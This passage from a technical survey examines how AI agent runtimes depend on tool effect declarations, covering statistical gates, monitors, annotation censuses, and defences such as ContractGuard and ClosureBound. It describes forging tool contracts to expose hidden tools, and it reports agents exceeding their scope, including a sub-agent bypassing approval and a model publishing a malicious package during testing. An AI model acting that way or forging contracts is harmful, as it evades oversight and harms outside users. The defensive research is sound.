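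More data makes the certificate look better but does not change what happens to the customers. The table shows the Clopper–Pearson bound for records that contain no harm, assuming the calls are independent.

| Calls recorded as harmless | 95% upper limit on recorded harm | Expected disclosures among them | True disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 60 | 20% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 599 | 20% |
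| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6,000 | 20% |

A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance difference between the rate in the sample and the rate in the population. The labelling error occurs at the same rate in both, so it doesn't average out.

Some labelling errors make a system safer, though much less useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a method that lets a model answer a question only when the estimated risk is low enough. Randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5% and the rate of risk-limit violations from 0.11 to zero.

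The reason is that most of the original labels were favourable, so random flips created more false alarms than misses. If the true harm rate is *h* and a share *η* of labels flips at random, the recorded rate becomes

*h* + *η*(1 − 2*h*),

which is higher than *h* whenever *h* is below 50%. With 2% true harm and 5% of labels flipped, the recorded rate is 6.8%. A misdeclared write only ever turns "harmful" into "harmless". If the labels miss a share *m* of the harmful calls and make no other mistakes, the recorded rate is *h*(1 − *m*), which is always too low. Robustness to random noise is therefore no evidence of robustness to wrong declarations.

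### Two worlds with the same record

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) proves that no statistical rule can recover the truth from the same records when they are equally compatible with safety and harm.

Imagine two versions of the company. In the safe one, an administrator has switched off the marketing integration on the production server. In the harmful one, it is still on. Both companies test against the same stand-in, so they have the same catalogue, arguments, results and harm labels. Call this whole record *O*. A decision rule takes *O*, and perhaps some random draws of its own, and returns "deploy", "hold" or no decision. If it returns no decision with probability *r*, then

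max{P(deploy in the harmful world), P(hold in the safe world)} ≥ (1 − *r*) / 2.

The proof takes three steps:

1. *O* has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the rule's random draws. The rule therefore deploys with the same probability *p* in both worlds, and holds with the same probability *q*.
2. Deploying is the error in the harmful world, so the chance of error there is *p*. Holding is the error in the safe world, so the chance of error there is *q*.
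3. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of *p* and *q* is at least (1 − *r*)/2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. A deterministic rule that never abstains is certain to be wrong in one of them. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the record, so the result is the same for 300 calls and 3 million.

Behera and Payal describe the theorem as an application of standard arguments and use a hospital example to show that such pairs of worlds are plausible. The hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records, and finds completed tasks and no immediate violations in its audit. The audit does not include the production settings that distinguish the safe world from the harmful one. In the safe world, the production system expires every token before the next shift. In the harmful world,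 a separately configured process renews some of the tokens, and a later routing change sends more records from a rare group of patients through those sessions.

They also built a benchmark of 272 matched pairs, each with a safe and a harmful version, in which an agent changes access rules, a schedule or the policy for a shared server. Each pair runs for 50 rounds. All 13,600 inputs to the decision rules were byte-for-byte identical between the two versions. Nine offline rules, ranging from "always hold" and fixed thresholds to sequential tests, made the same decisions in both versions of every pair.

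That outcome was inevitable once the inputs matched. The benchmark confirms that no information about the right answer leaked to the rules, but it doesn't rank the rules or estimate how often such pairs occur among real deployments. The figure of 272 also overstates the benchmark's variety, because the 100 access-rule pairs all share one audit pattern.

### Declared charges and realized losses

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measured the gap between declared and real harm in a simulation where harm is financial loss. Fifty purchasing agents work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered exposure over the period. Partway through, for 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, a supplier's price alert makes every agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase.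 The company can recover part of each purchase, 75% on average, and the rest counts as realized loss.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared two kinds of control in 300 runs. With separate limits on each agent, every purchase was permissible, yet the company's loss exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the second control, a shared ledger recorded a charge for each purchase before it went ahead. The charge was 52% of the purchase price, an estimate that the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. The ledger blocked any purchase that would take its total over $250,000. With correct charges, realized loss never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about 0.48 times it.

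The ledger keeps *declared charges* within the budget, provided that it identifies each agent correctly, keeps consistent balances, handles repeated requests safely and receives its charges from trusted specifications. Limiting *realized loss* also requires the charges to be right, including when many losses occur together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler explicitly exclude malicious type declarations and outdated prices from the ledger's guarantee.

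The simulation then tested several ways the charges could be wrong. In one, colluding agents misdeclared final transfers as refundable, and realized loss exceeded the company's tolerance in 77% of runs, even though the ledger kept declared charges within budget. The full design assigns types from a trusted registry to prevent this, so its protection against such losses depends heavily on that registry.

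Undercharging also did more damage than overcharging. Charging half the correct amount led to overspending in 32% of runs, with no warning from the ledger. Charging four times the correct amount let through only 5% of the proposed value, which an operator would notice immediately. When the price alert also reduced average recovery from 75% to 25%, overspending occurred in 59% of runs even with correctly declared types, because the charges were based on ordinary conditions.

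These percentages depend on the attack and parameters that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose, so they don't predict how often a real company would overspend. The ledger also isn't a conformal gate, but it has the same gap, because a program can perfectly enforce a limit on declared quantities while the real quantity exceeds it.

### What independently observed outcomes restore

The labels are at fault, not the statistics. If someone observes what each call did outside the agent's workspace and labels it without consulting the declaration, recorded harm and true harm are the same, and the last term in the inequality disappears. The calls must still go through the gate, and calibration must take place where writes actually take effect.

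Behera and Payal tested a version of this reply. After an update, their monitor collects fresh reports of whether harm occurred, divided into groups that the operator has listed in advance. With *G* groups and an accepted error *α*, the monitor places a margin around the observed harm rate after *n* reports from a group:

margin = √( ln(2*G* *n*(*n* + 1) / *α*) / (2*n*) ).

The statistical check approves the update if the upper limit for every group is at or below the tolerated rate, and holds it if any group's lower limit is above that rate. Otherwise it reports that the result is still undecided. The margin is anytime-valid, meaning its statistical guarantee holds no matter how often the results are checked or when testing stops.

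With a tolerated harm rate of 15%, the monitor correctly classified all 272 safe worlds and all 272 harmful ones by 20,000 attempted observations. Behera and Payal counted a world as correct if at least 16 of its 20 simulated data streams were. No offline rule could have told the safe world in each pair from the harmful one. After 1,000 observations, though, the monitor had not approved any safe worlds. In 18 harder settings, with smaller differences, rarer groups or missing reports, the monitor met the accuracy requirements by 20,000 observations in only 4, while another anytime-valid method met them in 9.

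A few correctly labeled calls are enough to catch `lookup_customer`. Suppose the company has 20 tools, treats each as a group, tolerates 1% harm and accepts a 5% error. An engineer checks the marketing service's database after each lookup. After six lookups and six disclosures, the margin is 0.93, so the lower limit on the harm rate is about 7% and the monitor holds the tool, which it could not do from 30,000 wrongly labeled records. Clearing a correctly declared tool under the same formula would take roughly 150,000 calls without harm, although a test with a fixed sample size needs only about 300.

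The monitor's guarantee assumes that outcomes are yes-or-no and independent, that the harm rate within each group is stable, that the list of groups is complete, and that whether a report is missing is unrelated to harm. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for external writes. A company that monitors only its own systems will record a wrongly altered file but miss a disclosure to someone else's database. Most of its missing reports would then be about harmful writes, and the monitor can't detect that by itself.

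If observing every call is too expensive, the company can audit a sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes how to use a hand-labelled audit to measure and subtract the bias in AI-generated labels. It also warns that misses are hard to find when they are a small part of a large unflagged group. In its application, 13% of job postings had the feature of interest and the AI missed 55% of those, so a random audit of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, spread over ten categories.

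Random audits would find `lookup_customer` quickly, because 15 calls chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one lookup. If the tool made up only 0.1% of calls, it would take 2,995 random audits to have a 95% chance of including one. Checking a few calls to every tool is more efficient, at least for tools that write every time.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a more general method for choosing audits, which sends experts the labels that matter most for the final score and has anytime-valid guarantees. The method treats the expert's answer as the truth, though the paper acknowledges that experts can also be wrong. An expert who read only the agent's transcript would miss the disclosure by `lookup_customer`, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as a network log or the marketing service's own records. With such evidence, an audit can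 estimate the term that the original bound left out.

"Cannot" therefore means only that a rule can't distinguish a safe tool from a harmful one when everything it uses has the same distribution in both cases. A network log, a receipt from the outside service or the tool's source code can each provide evidence that differs between the two. Knowledge about tools in general can also help. If the company knew that one in a hundred such tools was misdeclared, it could deploy them all and be wrong about 1% of them. But that figure would have to come from somewhere other than the record, and it wouldn't identify the misdeclared tools.

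Correct labels also don't guarantee a useful gate. Suppose the marketing integration is active for only some customers, so that 20% of lookups disclose data, and nothing available before the call shows which ones. Yu and colleagues prove that such a gate must treat harmful and harmless calls alike. If a call is harmful with probability *p*, keeping expected harm within *α* means blocking at least a fraction 1 − *α*/*p* of harmless calls. With *p* = 20% and *α* = 1%, that is at least 95% of the harmless lookups.

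Monitoring in production also has the problem that labels arrive after the harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once observed loss reached the company's tolerance. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss reports instantly, and 2.2 times when the reports arrived 50 time steps late. The simulated company could recover part of its money, but by the time the monitor holds `lookup_customer`, the marketing service already has the details of six customers.

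## How often tool declarations are missing or wrong

A tool can have no declaration, one that is too coarse for the decision at hand, or one that is detailed but false. Misdeclared writes mostly come from false declarations, which are the hardest to count because each tool's actual behavior has to be checked. `lookup_customer` has a value for all four MCP annotations, so it would rank among the best-documented tools in a survey that only counted annotations.

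### How many tools have annotations

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of annotations on public MCP servers. They started from the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers on 27 July 2026. They left out about half because these had no remote address and could only be examined by running their code. They sent the other 9,234 an anonymous request for a list of tools. Of those, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and almost all the rest failed to connect. The replies covered 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

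| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher (54,064 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool that isn't declared read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

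One publisher, listed as io.github.pipeworx-io, runs 1,274 of the servers that replied and supplies 45.0% of the tools. Each of its tools has all four annotations, and most have the same four values, which suggests a template. The right-hand column, where almost half the tools have no annotations, is therefore more relevant to a company that picks tools from many publishers.

Other publishers vary their annotations, but not by much. Among servers that offer several tools and annotate at least one, 76.7% use more than one combination of values, but on a typical server with annotations, the most common combination covers about four-fifths of the tools.

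Under MCP's pessimistic defaults, a missing annotation usually gives the user an unnecessary prompt. Tools declared read-only are more worrying because runtimes let them through. They make up at least 52.8% of the census, or 26.0% without the largest publisher. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so they can't say how many of those declarations are true. They would have recorded `readOnlyHint` as true for both a correctly declared lookup and the misdeclared `lookup_customer`.

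### Whether the annotations are detailed enough

`destructiveHint` is the only annotation mainly about risk. Tool authors set it on 65.8% of tools in the census, but usually on tools they also declared read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that a runtime can use to tell destructive writes from milder ones. Read-only tools don't need that distinction, but 34.2% of tools don't set the hint at all, and the runtime has to treat any of these that write as destructive.

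Even a full set of MCP annotations leaves out a lot. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which external effects can go wrong, such as paying an invoice twice because the first acknowledgement got lost, and work out what a tool would have to provide to rule out each one. MCP's annotations partly address duplicate payments, because `idempotentHint` declares that a repeat is safe, but they don't supply a key for recognising the repeat. They provide nothing a runtime could rely on for the other seven.

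In one of their examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels them. The hotel booking is cancelled without a problem, but the flight is non-refundable. No combination of the four annotations could have indicated to the runtime which booking to make last.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to measure how much this coarseness matters on real tools. They sort tool calls into five classes:

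- **R0:** the call changes nothing.
- **R1:** the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- **R2:** a further action can make up for the change at a known, limited cost.
- **R3:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- **R4:** nobody can reverse the effect, as when data reaches an outsider.

Their registry assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. For 481 of these tools, on 14 servers, they also found annotations they could compare with the assigned classes. They mapped read-only tools to R0 and all other open-world tools to R4. They mapped the remaining tools to R1 if non-destructive and R3 if destructive.

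The translated annotations differed from the registry for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The annotated class was more severe for 85 of them and milder for 33. If a runtime asked for approval from R2 upward, relying on the annotations would cause 41 prompts that the registry's classes don't require and skip 20 that they do.

Most of these disagreements don't mean that an annotation is false. The translation can't produce R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools had to differ. It also puts every open-world write in R4, even if the user could easily undo it. A tool that alters a record in a cloud service might have four accurate annotations and still end up in the wrong class.

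Of the 481 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's table, 292 had read-only annotations. The registry puts 280 of those in R0, two in R1 and ten in R4. If the registry is right, about 4% of the read-only hints are on tools that can change or disclose something.

The registry may be wrong, however. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only human reviewer, examined 150 tools. Sufi rated the first nine interactively, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for another 139, and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Of the 73 that differed, 67 were more severe than the registry's.

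The sample deliberately included every available R1 and R2 tool, which are the hardest to classify, so the 50.7% match rate doesn't give an error rate for the whole registry. The AI proposals also contained mistakes. One put `browser_find` in R0 without accounting for an option that saves the output to a file. The registry classifies a tool by its broadest possible effect, so some of the ten R4 tools may be harmless in most calls. Waghmare and Sufi call the labels draft judgments and don't claim that either side of the comparison is the truth. I would treat the 4% as a reason to check read-only hints more closely, rather than as an estimate of how many are false.

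### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, read the code instead. Their definition has two parts. Let Φ stand for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its environment, each with a claimed and an actual version. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The condition on Ψ is the reverse of Zhang and Zhang's soundness condition. It flags a tool if the description omits any of the tool's actual effects. "Description" here means the tool's name, argument schema and plain-language text. The check does not cover the four annotations.

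Their program, DCIChecker, never runs the tool. It works in four steps:

1. It searches a server's Python source for the usual ways of registering a tool, and collects each tool's description and main function.
2. It follows calls from that function to others in the same project, up to three levels deep, and gathers the code. It separately lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file changes, with their arguments where it can work them out.
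3. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts. One asks whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, a third prompt presents both explanations and asks for a final decision.

Detection depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. On 400 real, manually checked tools, the prompt about consistency caught only 47.2% of the inconsistent ones, but the prompt about inconsistency caught them all, although about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent. With a third prompt to settle disagreements, DCIChecker caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools, and 96.0% of its flags were correct. The third prompt was needed for 38% of the tools.

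Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. 2,170 of the tools had no description, possibly because some developers don't know that the Python toolkit takes it from a comment in the code. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030 as inconsistent. That is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could check.

The true rate is probably a little higher. To build the set of 400, Shi and colleagues drew 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two authors checked each tool independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses. But DCIChecker passes about eight times as many tools as it flags, so misses matter more in the full sample than in the balanced one. Applying both error rates to the full sample gives

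0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 2,209 inconsistent tools,

or about 13% of those with descriptions. On the same arithmetic, DCIChecker catches about 83% of inconsistent tools rather than 97.5%. Five misses are too few to pin this down, and the 95% interval for the miss rate alone runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%.

Most of the inconsistencies aren't hidden writes. Shi and colleagues classify 75.2% as mismatches in the tool's purpose, and the largest group, 35.4% of the total, is tools that do less than their descriptions claim. For example, a tool might claim to search cloud storage but search only the local disk, which would annoy users without disclosing their data.

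The other 24.8%, about 473 tools, have undeclared side effects. These include heavy use of computing resources, lasting changes to the system's state, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. So some of the 473 tools have no undeclared writes, and others write only to the local machine. But the figure leaves out some tools with undeclared writes, because Shi and colleagues count each tool once, under its main type. The next five examples from their paper all have both a mismatch in function and an undeclared side effect.

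| Description | What the code does | Is it a misdeclared external write? |
|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to Markdown | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | Yes |
| Runs SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database | Runs any SQL statement and commits the changes | Yes, if the statement writes and the database is outside the workspace |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves | Submits the order without asking | Not quite: the description includes the order, but the promised safeguard is missing |
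| Saves generated server code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions | Probably not, since it affects only the saved file |
| Echoes a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | No, it reveals data without changing anything |

The PDF converter is the closest match to `lookup_customer` because it also completes the visible task while sending a copy of the data to an outside company.

DCIChecker would have a good chance of catching `lookup_customer` if its Python source were available, because the request to the marketing service would appear in the list of network operations. On test cases the researchers constructed, it caught all 40 data leaks and 39 of 40 undeclared state changes. Conventional code scanners aren't built for this comparison, and Semgrep, a widely used one, flagged only 5 of the 197 inconsistent real tools. But if `lookup_customer` called another of the company's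 services, and that service contacted the marketing company, the code DCIChecker gathers would show only an ordinary internal request.

The inconsistent tools are also unevenly spread. Servers with three or more of them make up 8.27% of the sample but contain 60.3% of the cases, and 35.0% of servers have at least one. An agent connected to five servers drawn at random from this sample would therefore have about an 88% chance of having at least one inconsistent tool, although the inconsistency would most likely be an overstated feature rather than a hidden write. The clustering helps an operator a little, since one bad description is a good reason to check the server's other tools.

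Studies of malicious servers give much smaller numbers because they look for attacks rather than careless omissions. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries, scanned servers from four of them, and found 18 with suspicious descriptions. They mainly looked for text that attackers write to steer a model, so their count would probably leave out a server whose developer simply forgot to mention an upload.

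### Reports of unexpected writes

Incident reports should show misdeclared writes happening in practice. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a programming language for agents, collects four cases of agents doing something their users hadn't expected. The original reports attribute these cases to quite different causes.

Issue 21827 in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex describes a sub-agent that was assigned a read-only code review but called an image-generation tool, which saved an unrelated picture outside the code repository. A user called BenLink64 opened the issue under a title that suggested prompt injection or a corrupted tool call, and a contributor classified it as model behaviour. The image tool worked normally, but the sub-agent should not have called it. Users of another coding tool, Cursor, have seen the same thing, and a reply to the forum report *Generating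 unnecessary images* describes it as a known quirk of GPT-5.2.

The case still shows that checking only the files in the repository can miss writes. Those files were unchanged, so the review would have looked read-only.

Another case concerns aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. A user who wanted a patch to review found that the `--show-diffs` option modified the files, and that adding `--dry-run` produced no patch. Tan and colleagues trace this to issue 2618 in aider's repository, from 2024, and describe it as a design limitation for which a maintainer discussed a workaround. Aider's documentation accurately says that the option shows diffs "when committing changes", but the option's name was easy to misread. A model choosing tools by name could make the same mistake.

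In Goose, an open-source agent, a parent session required the user's approval for sensitive tools. It delegated work to a second agent, which started in automatic mode and ran such tools without asking. A user called benthecarman reported this as issue 11778, and a maintainer acknowledged it. The tool declarations may well have been correct. Better declarations would not have helped, because the second agent's calls never reached the approval check.

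The most serious case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity tests. The testers told Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and the package affected outside users. This external write followed from a false statement about the test environment rather than about a tool. Stand-ins create the reverse problem, since a call to one is harmless in the test but the same call is harmful in production.

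None of the four cases involves a tool with a false effect declaration. This is only weak evidence that such tools are rare, because Tan and colleagues chose the cases to motivate a programming language, not to survey incidents. Users are also less likely to report misdeclared writes. The user in the Codex case found a strange picture, but the employee who uses `lookup_customer` gets a correct answer and has no reason to report a problem.

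### From tools to calls

An operator ultimately wants to know how often calls do harm through misdeclared writes. For an agent with a given set of tools, that rate is

Σₜ *q*ₜ *w*ₜ *h*ₜ,

where *q*ₜ is the share of calls that go to tool *t*, *w*ₜ is the chance that such a call makes an external write missing from the declaration, and *h*ₜ is the chance that the write does harm. The census and the two comparisons count tools, and don't supply any of these three quantities.

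The share of misdeclared tools can differ greatly from the share of affected calls because some tools are used more than others. In the earlier example, `lookup_customer` was one of the company's 20 tools but received 20% of the calls, so the share of misdeclared tools (5%) would understate the share of affected calls by a factor of four. If nobody ever called `lookup_customer`, its misdeclaration would cause no harm.

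The code gives only a rough estimate of *w*ₜ, because a write in the source may depend on a setting that most users leave off. Harm varies even more. Shi and colleagues illustrate their definition with a weather tool that also reports each queried city to an analytics service. Most people would mind that undeclared external write far less than one that disclosed a customer's details.

The studies also cover different tools. Trofimov and Novikov recorded the annotations of remote servers without examining their code, while Shi and colleagues examined Python code without checking the annotations. Only Waghmare and Sufi compared annotations with a judgment about each tool's effects, for 481 tools with labels they don't regard as settled. None of the studies covers private servers, including the kind that would run `lookup_customer`. A company can ask its own developers what a tool does, which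 should help, but an internal tool has fewer outside readers who might notice an error in its description.

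## The case for trusting declarations by their source

A company that can't tell how many of its declarations are wrong can still decide whose declarations it accepts. The argument for this approach is that every guarantee depends on something the company has to trust. If it checked `lookup_customer` by reading the code, it would have to trust the reader, and if it watched the tool's network traffic, it would have to trust the log. The practical task is therefore to control who writes each declaration, who reviews it, and which version of the tool it covers.

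Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, argue that this task is easier than making a model resist persuasion. A declaration, unlike a model's behavior, is a fixed text that someone can sign.

### Four systems that state the assumption

Designers of agent runtimes acknowledge that they rely on declarations. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a language for writing permissions such as "send the public part of this report to Alice, once". Their checker is written in Lean, a language in which developers can prove properties of their code. It compares each call with the permissions and deducts from the allowance before the tool runs, so failed attempts also count. The proofs cover the checker but not the tools, and Shivakumar and colleagues state the condition they depend on: "Tools must perform only declared effects". If `lookup_customer` declared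 only a read, the checker would never count the disclosure as a send, even though every proof would still be correct.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tracks who may see the information an agent has read and blocks calls that would send it to anyone else. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 test episodes, but the paper assumes accurate tool contracts and warns that misconfigured ones can create false assurance.

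*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) presents and tests the HCP runtime, which checks the caller, the resource and the permission for each call. The runtime blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks, as did a separately built gateway with the same rules. Both depend on adapters, the code that connects the runtime to each tool. Liu declines to call these adapters "partially trusted" because the term would obscure how much depends on them.

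*ATM* (Huang, 2026) addresses cases where several coding agents try to change the same files. Adapters declare which regions each change would touch and what depends on those regions. A broker then lets the changes proceed together, puts them in order, or blocks them. The adapters must overstate possible conflicts rather than understate them, which is much the same as the soundness condition.

| System | What declarations must get right | What the guarantee leaves out | Response to missing information |
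|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Every effect of a tool, and the data its results depend on | Errors in the tools, the content scanners or the Python code around the checker | Denies a call that has no matching permission |
| APPA | The sensitivity of a tool's results, its effects and its preconditions | Faulty tool implementations and timing side channels | Treats the results as unknown, and blocks them at a sensitive destination unless a registered check can classify them |
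| HCP | Permissions needed, effects, accepted kinds of data, and the resource actually used | Malicious declarations, dishonest resource lookups and compromised adapters | Denies a call that has no matching permission |
| ATM | All writes and possible conflicts | Complete tracking of dependencies at run time, and whether the resulting code is correct | Orders the changes, seeks a finer description or blocks them |

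APPA's handling of missing labels would not help here. If `lookup_customer` had no label, APPA would let the call run and treat the *returned record* as unknown. A later attempt to email that record could fail, but the marketing service would already have a copy.

### Admitting a server step by step

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving the model every tool they might offer, such as one that deletes a whole mailbox. The resulting extension to MCP works as follows:

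1. The server's operator publishes a small signed file at a fixed web address. The file, called a clearance assertion, names the server, its publisher, its version and the sensitivity level that it is cleared to handle. It can also list the hosts for which it is valid.
2. The runtime looks up the signer's key in a list that the company locked at startup. It rejects keys that are unknown, have expired or lack approval for the claimed level.
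3. The runtime verifies the signature, which covers the level and the host list, so nobody can change either one after signing.
4. The runtime checks that the level is high enough for the call. If the file lists hosts, the server must be on one of them, which stops an attacker from copying a valid file to another address.
5. At each call, the runtime repeats these checks and looks for the tool's name in a closed list that the company keeps for that server. It refuses any other tool, even if the server advertises it and the model requests it.
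6. The runtime logs each admission decision and each refused tool. The log links every entry cryptographically to the previous one, so an auditor can detect later deletions and changes.

In strict mode, the runtime refuses a server that fails these checks. In open mode, it issues a warning and lets the company decide. The expiry date applies to the signer's key, and individual assertions can't yet expire or be revoked separately.

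Metere tested the gate with attacks written by a language model. The gate refused all 31 altered tool names and all 12 invalid assertions, and accepted both valid assertions. In a larger campaign, the model Llama 3.2 produced 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 distinct forged assertions. The gate refused them all, and none of the calls reached the network.

The larger campaign adds less evidence than its size suggests. Metere points out that a more capable model would have failed in the same way, because the gate accepts only exact names and the model never had a signing key. The hand-built tests were more useful because they exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied an assertion to its host.

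None of these tests involved an admitted tool with a hidden effect, which Metere leaves to other safeguards. The signed file has no field for what each tool does, so `lookup_customer` would pass every step. It runs on the company's own server, under the company's own key, and appears on the closed list. The log would show that the company had admitted the server, but not what the tool then did.

Google's servers don't publish such a file, so a local connector's signed manifest takes its place. One person then vouches for the server and another runs its code.

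### When someone tampers with the contracts

Iyer and Babu studied attacks on the declarations themselves, which they call tool contracts. They started from their own earlier defence, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which hides tools from an agent so that an attacker's text can't persuade it to call them. Each contract lists what a tool needs before it can run, its effects, its risk and the permission it requires. The gate computes the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the model only the first tool in that sequence. It withholds a high-risk tool if the required permission is missing.

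Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. `send_email` doesn't help produce one, so the gate hides it. Relabeling the tool as low-risk changes nothing, because the gate hides it before checking its risk. But an attacker can rewrite its contract to declare that `send_email` needs no preparation and produces the summary by itself. The tool then looks like the easiest way to get the summary, so the gate shows it to the model.

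In a test on eight high-risk tools, forging the effects and preconditions together exposed the dangerous tool every time. Changing only the risk label or only the required permission exposed it in 25% of cases, and changing only the effects or only the preconditions never did. Iyer and Babu conclude that the fields describing what a tool needs and does deserve more protection than its risk label.

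The attack is also an exception to the rule that only omissions are dangerous. That rule holds when a monitor uses declared effects only to identify risks. This gate also uses them as reasons to use a tool, so falsely declaring an extra effect can expose a tool that should have stayed hidden.

Their defence, ContractGuard, compares the contracts with a trusted reference copy before the gate reads them. It has three layers:

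- **Signed provenance** replaces a contract from an untrusted signer with the reference copy, or drops the tool if there is no such copy.
- **Contract attestation** checks the fields of a properly signed contract against the reference and restores any that differ.
- **Runtime effect verification** compares a tool's output with its declared effects and discards anything undeclared before it can influence the gate's later decisions.

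The table shows how often each attack succeeded in a simulation as Iyer and Babu added the layers.

| Attack | No defence | Provenance | Provenance and attestation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrusted signer forges a tool's effects | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's contract claims to grant a permission it shouldn't | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A tool's output grants a permission that its contract omits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

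They also searched through every combination of contract changes in their model, 256 for each of the eight tools. With only the first one or two layers, some combination succeeded against every tool except one that the agent could legitimately use anyway. With all three layers, no combination succeeded. They had used the search to find an error in an earlier version of the second layer, which let an attacker bypass that layer by deleting the permission a tool required. Tests with six commercially hosted models matched the simulation. Without the defence, forged effects succeeded in every trial and undeclared outputs in 88%. Neither succeeded against the full defence.

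These results depend on the reference copy being correct. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that ContractGuard offers no defence against an attacker who replaces that copy, because it would restore the attacker's values. The reference copy for `lookup_customer` is wrong even without an attack, because it contains a colleague's honest mistake. If an engineer corrected the live declaration but forgot to correct the reference, the second layer would restore the mistake.

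The third layer wouldn't help either, because it inspects the tool's output, which contains only the customer's record. Even when this layer finds an undeclared effect, the tool has already run, so it is too late to recall an email or a payment.

### Assigning effects from evidence

A runtime can also assign the effect type itself instead of letting the caller choose it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a registry to do this, which keeps purchasing agents from misdeclaring their transfers. Before each call, the registry assigns an effect type based on the tool's identity and signed specification, and on the endpoint and request format to which the call resolves. Afterwards, a settlement receipt confirms what happened, and operators can use it to correct future charges.

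If the registry can't identify an effect, it assigns the call to the most severe matching class. It might therefore treat an unfamiliar refundable payment as final, but an operator would notice that kind of mistake.

This is better than relying on an author's label alone, because an agent can't easily disguise the address that its request reaches. But the registry identifies only the endpoint of the call it handles. For `lookup_customer`, that is the company's own lookup service, which the registry would classify as a read. The high default charge for unknown effects would not apply, because this effect is misclassified rather than unknown. The registry's trusted base includes its auditors and the code that wraps each tool, and its designers acknowledge that a charge is only as trustworthy as the specification's author and auditor.

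### Tying an approval to exact versions

A correct declaration can become false when the code behind it changes. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for Skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular task. In the paper's example, a user authorizes version 1.3 of a Skill called `invoice-pay` to make one payment. The Skill relies on version 2.1 of a helper called `bank-wire`. The helper later updates itself to version 2.2, which contacts an analytics service and changes the payment's recipient, but the signature on `invoice-pay` remains valid.

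Their system, ClosureBound, ties the approval to everything the Skill uses. It first lists the files, helper Skills, packages, tools, models and services involved, with their versions and the connections between them. It condenses this list into one cryptographic fingerprint, *ρ*, which changes if any item or connection does. The user's approval records the fingerprint and a ceiling, *A*, on the permitted effects. Just before an effect *e* becomes permanent, the system rebuilds the list and allows the effect only if

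*ρ*(now) = *ρ*(approved) and *e* ∈ *A* ∩ *A*(now),

where *A*(now) is the set of effects that current policy and the current contracts allow. The full rule also checks the purpose, the recipient and whether the approval is still fresh. If the fingerprint differs, the system denies the call or requests a new approval. It also denies the call if it can't pin a dependency to an exact version.

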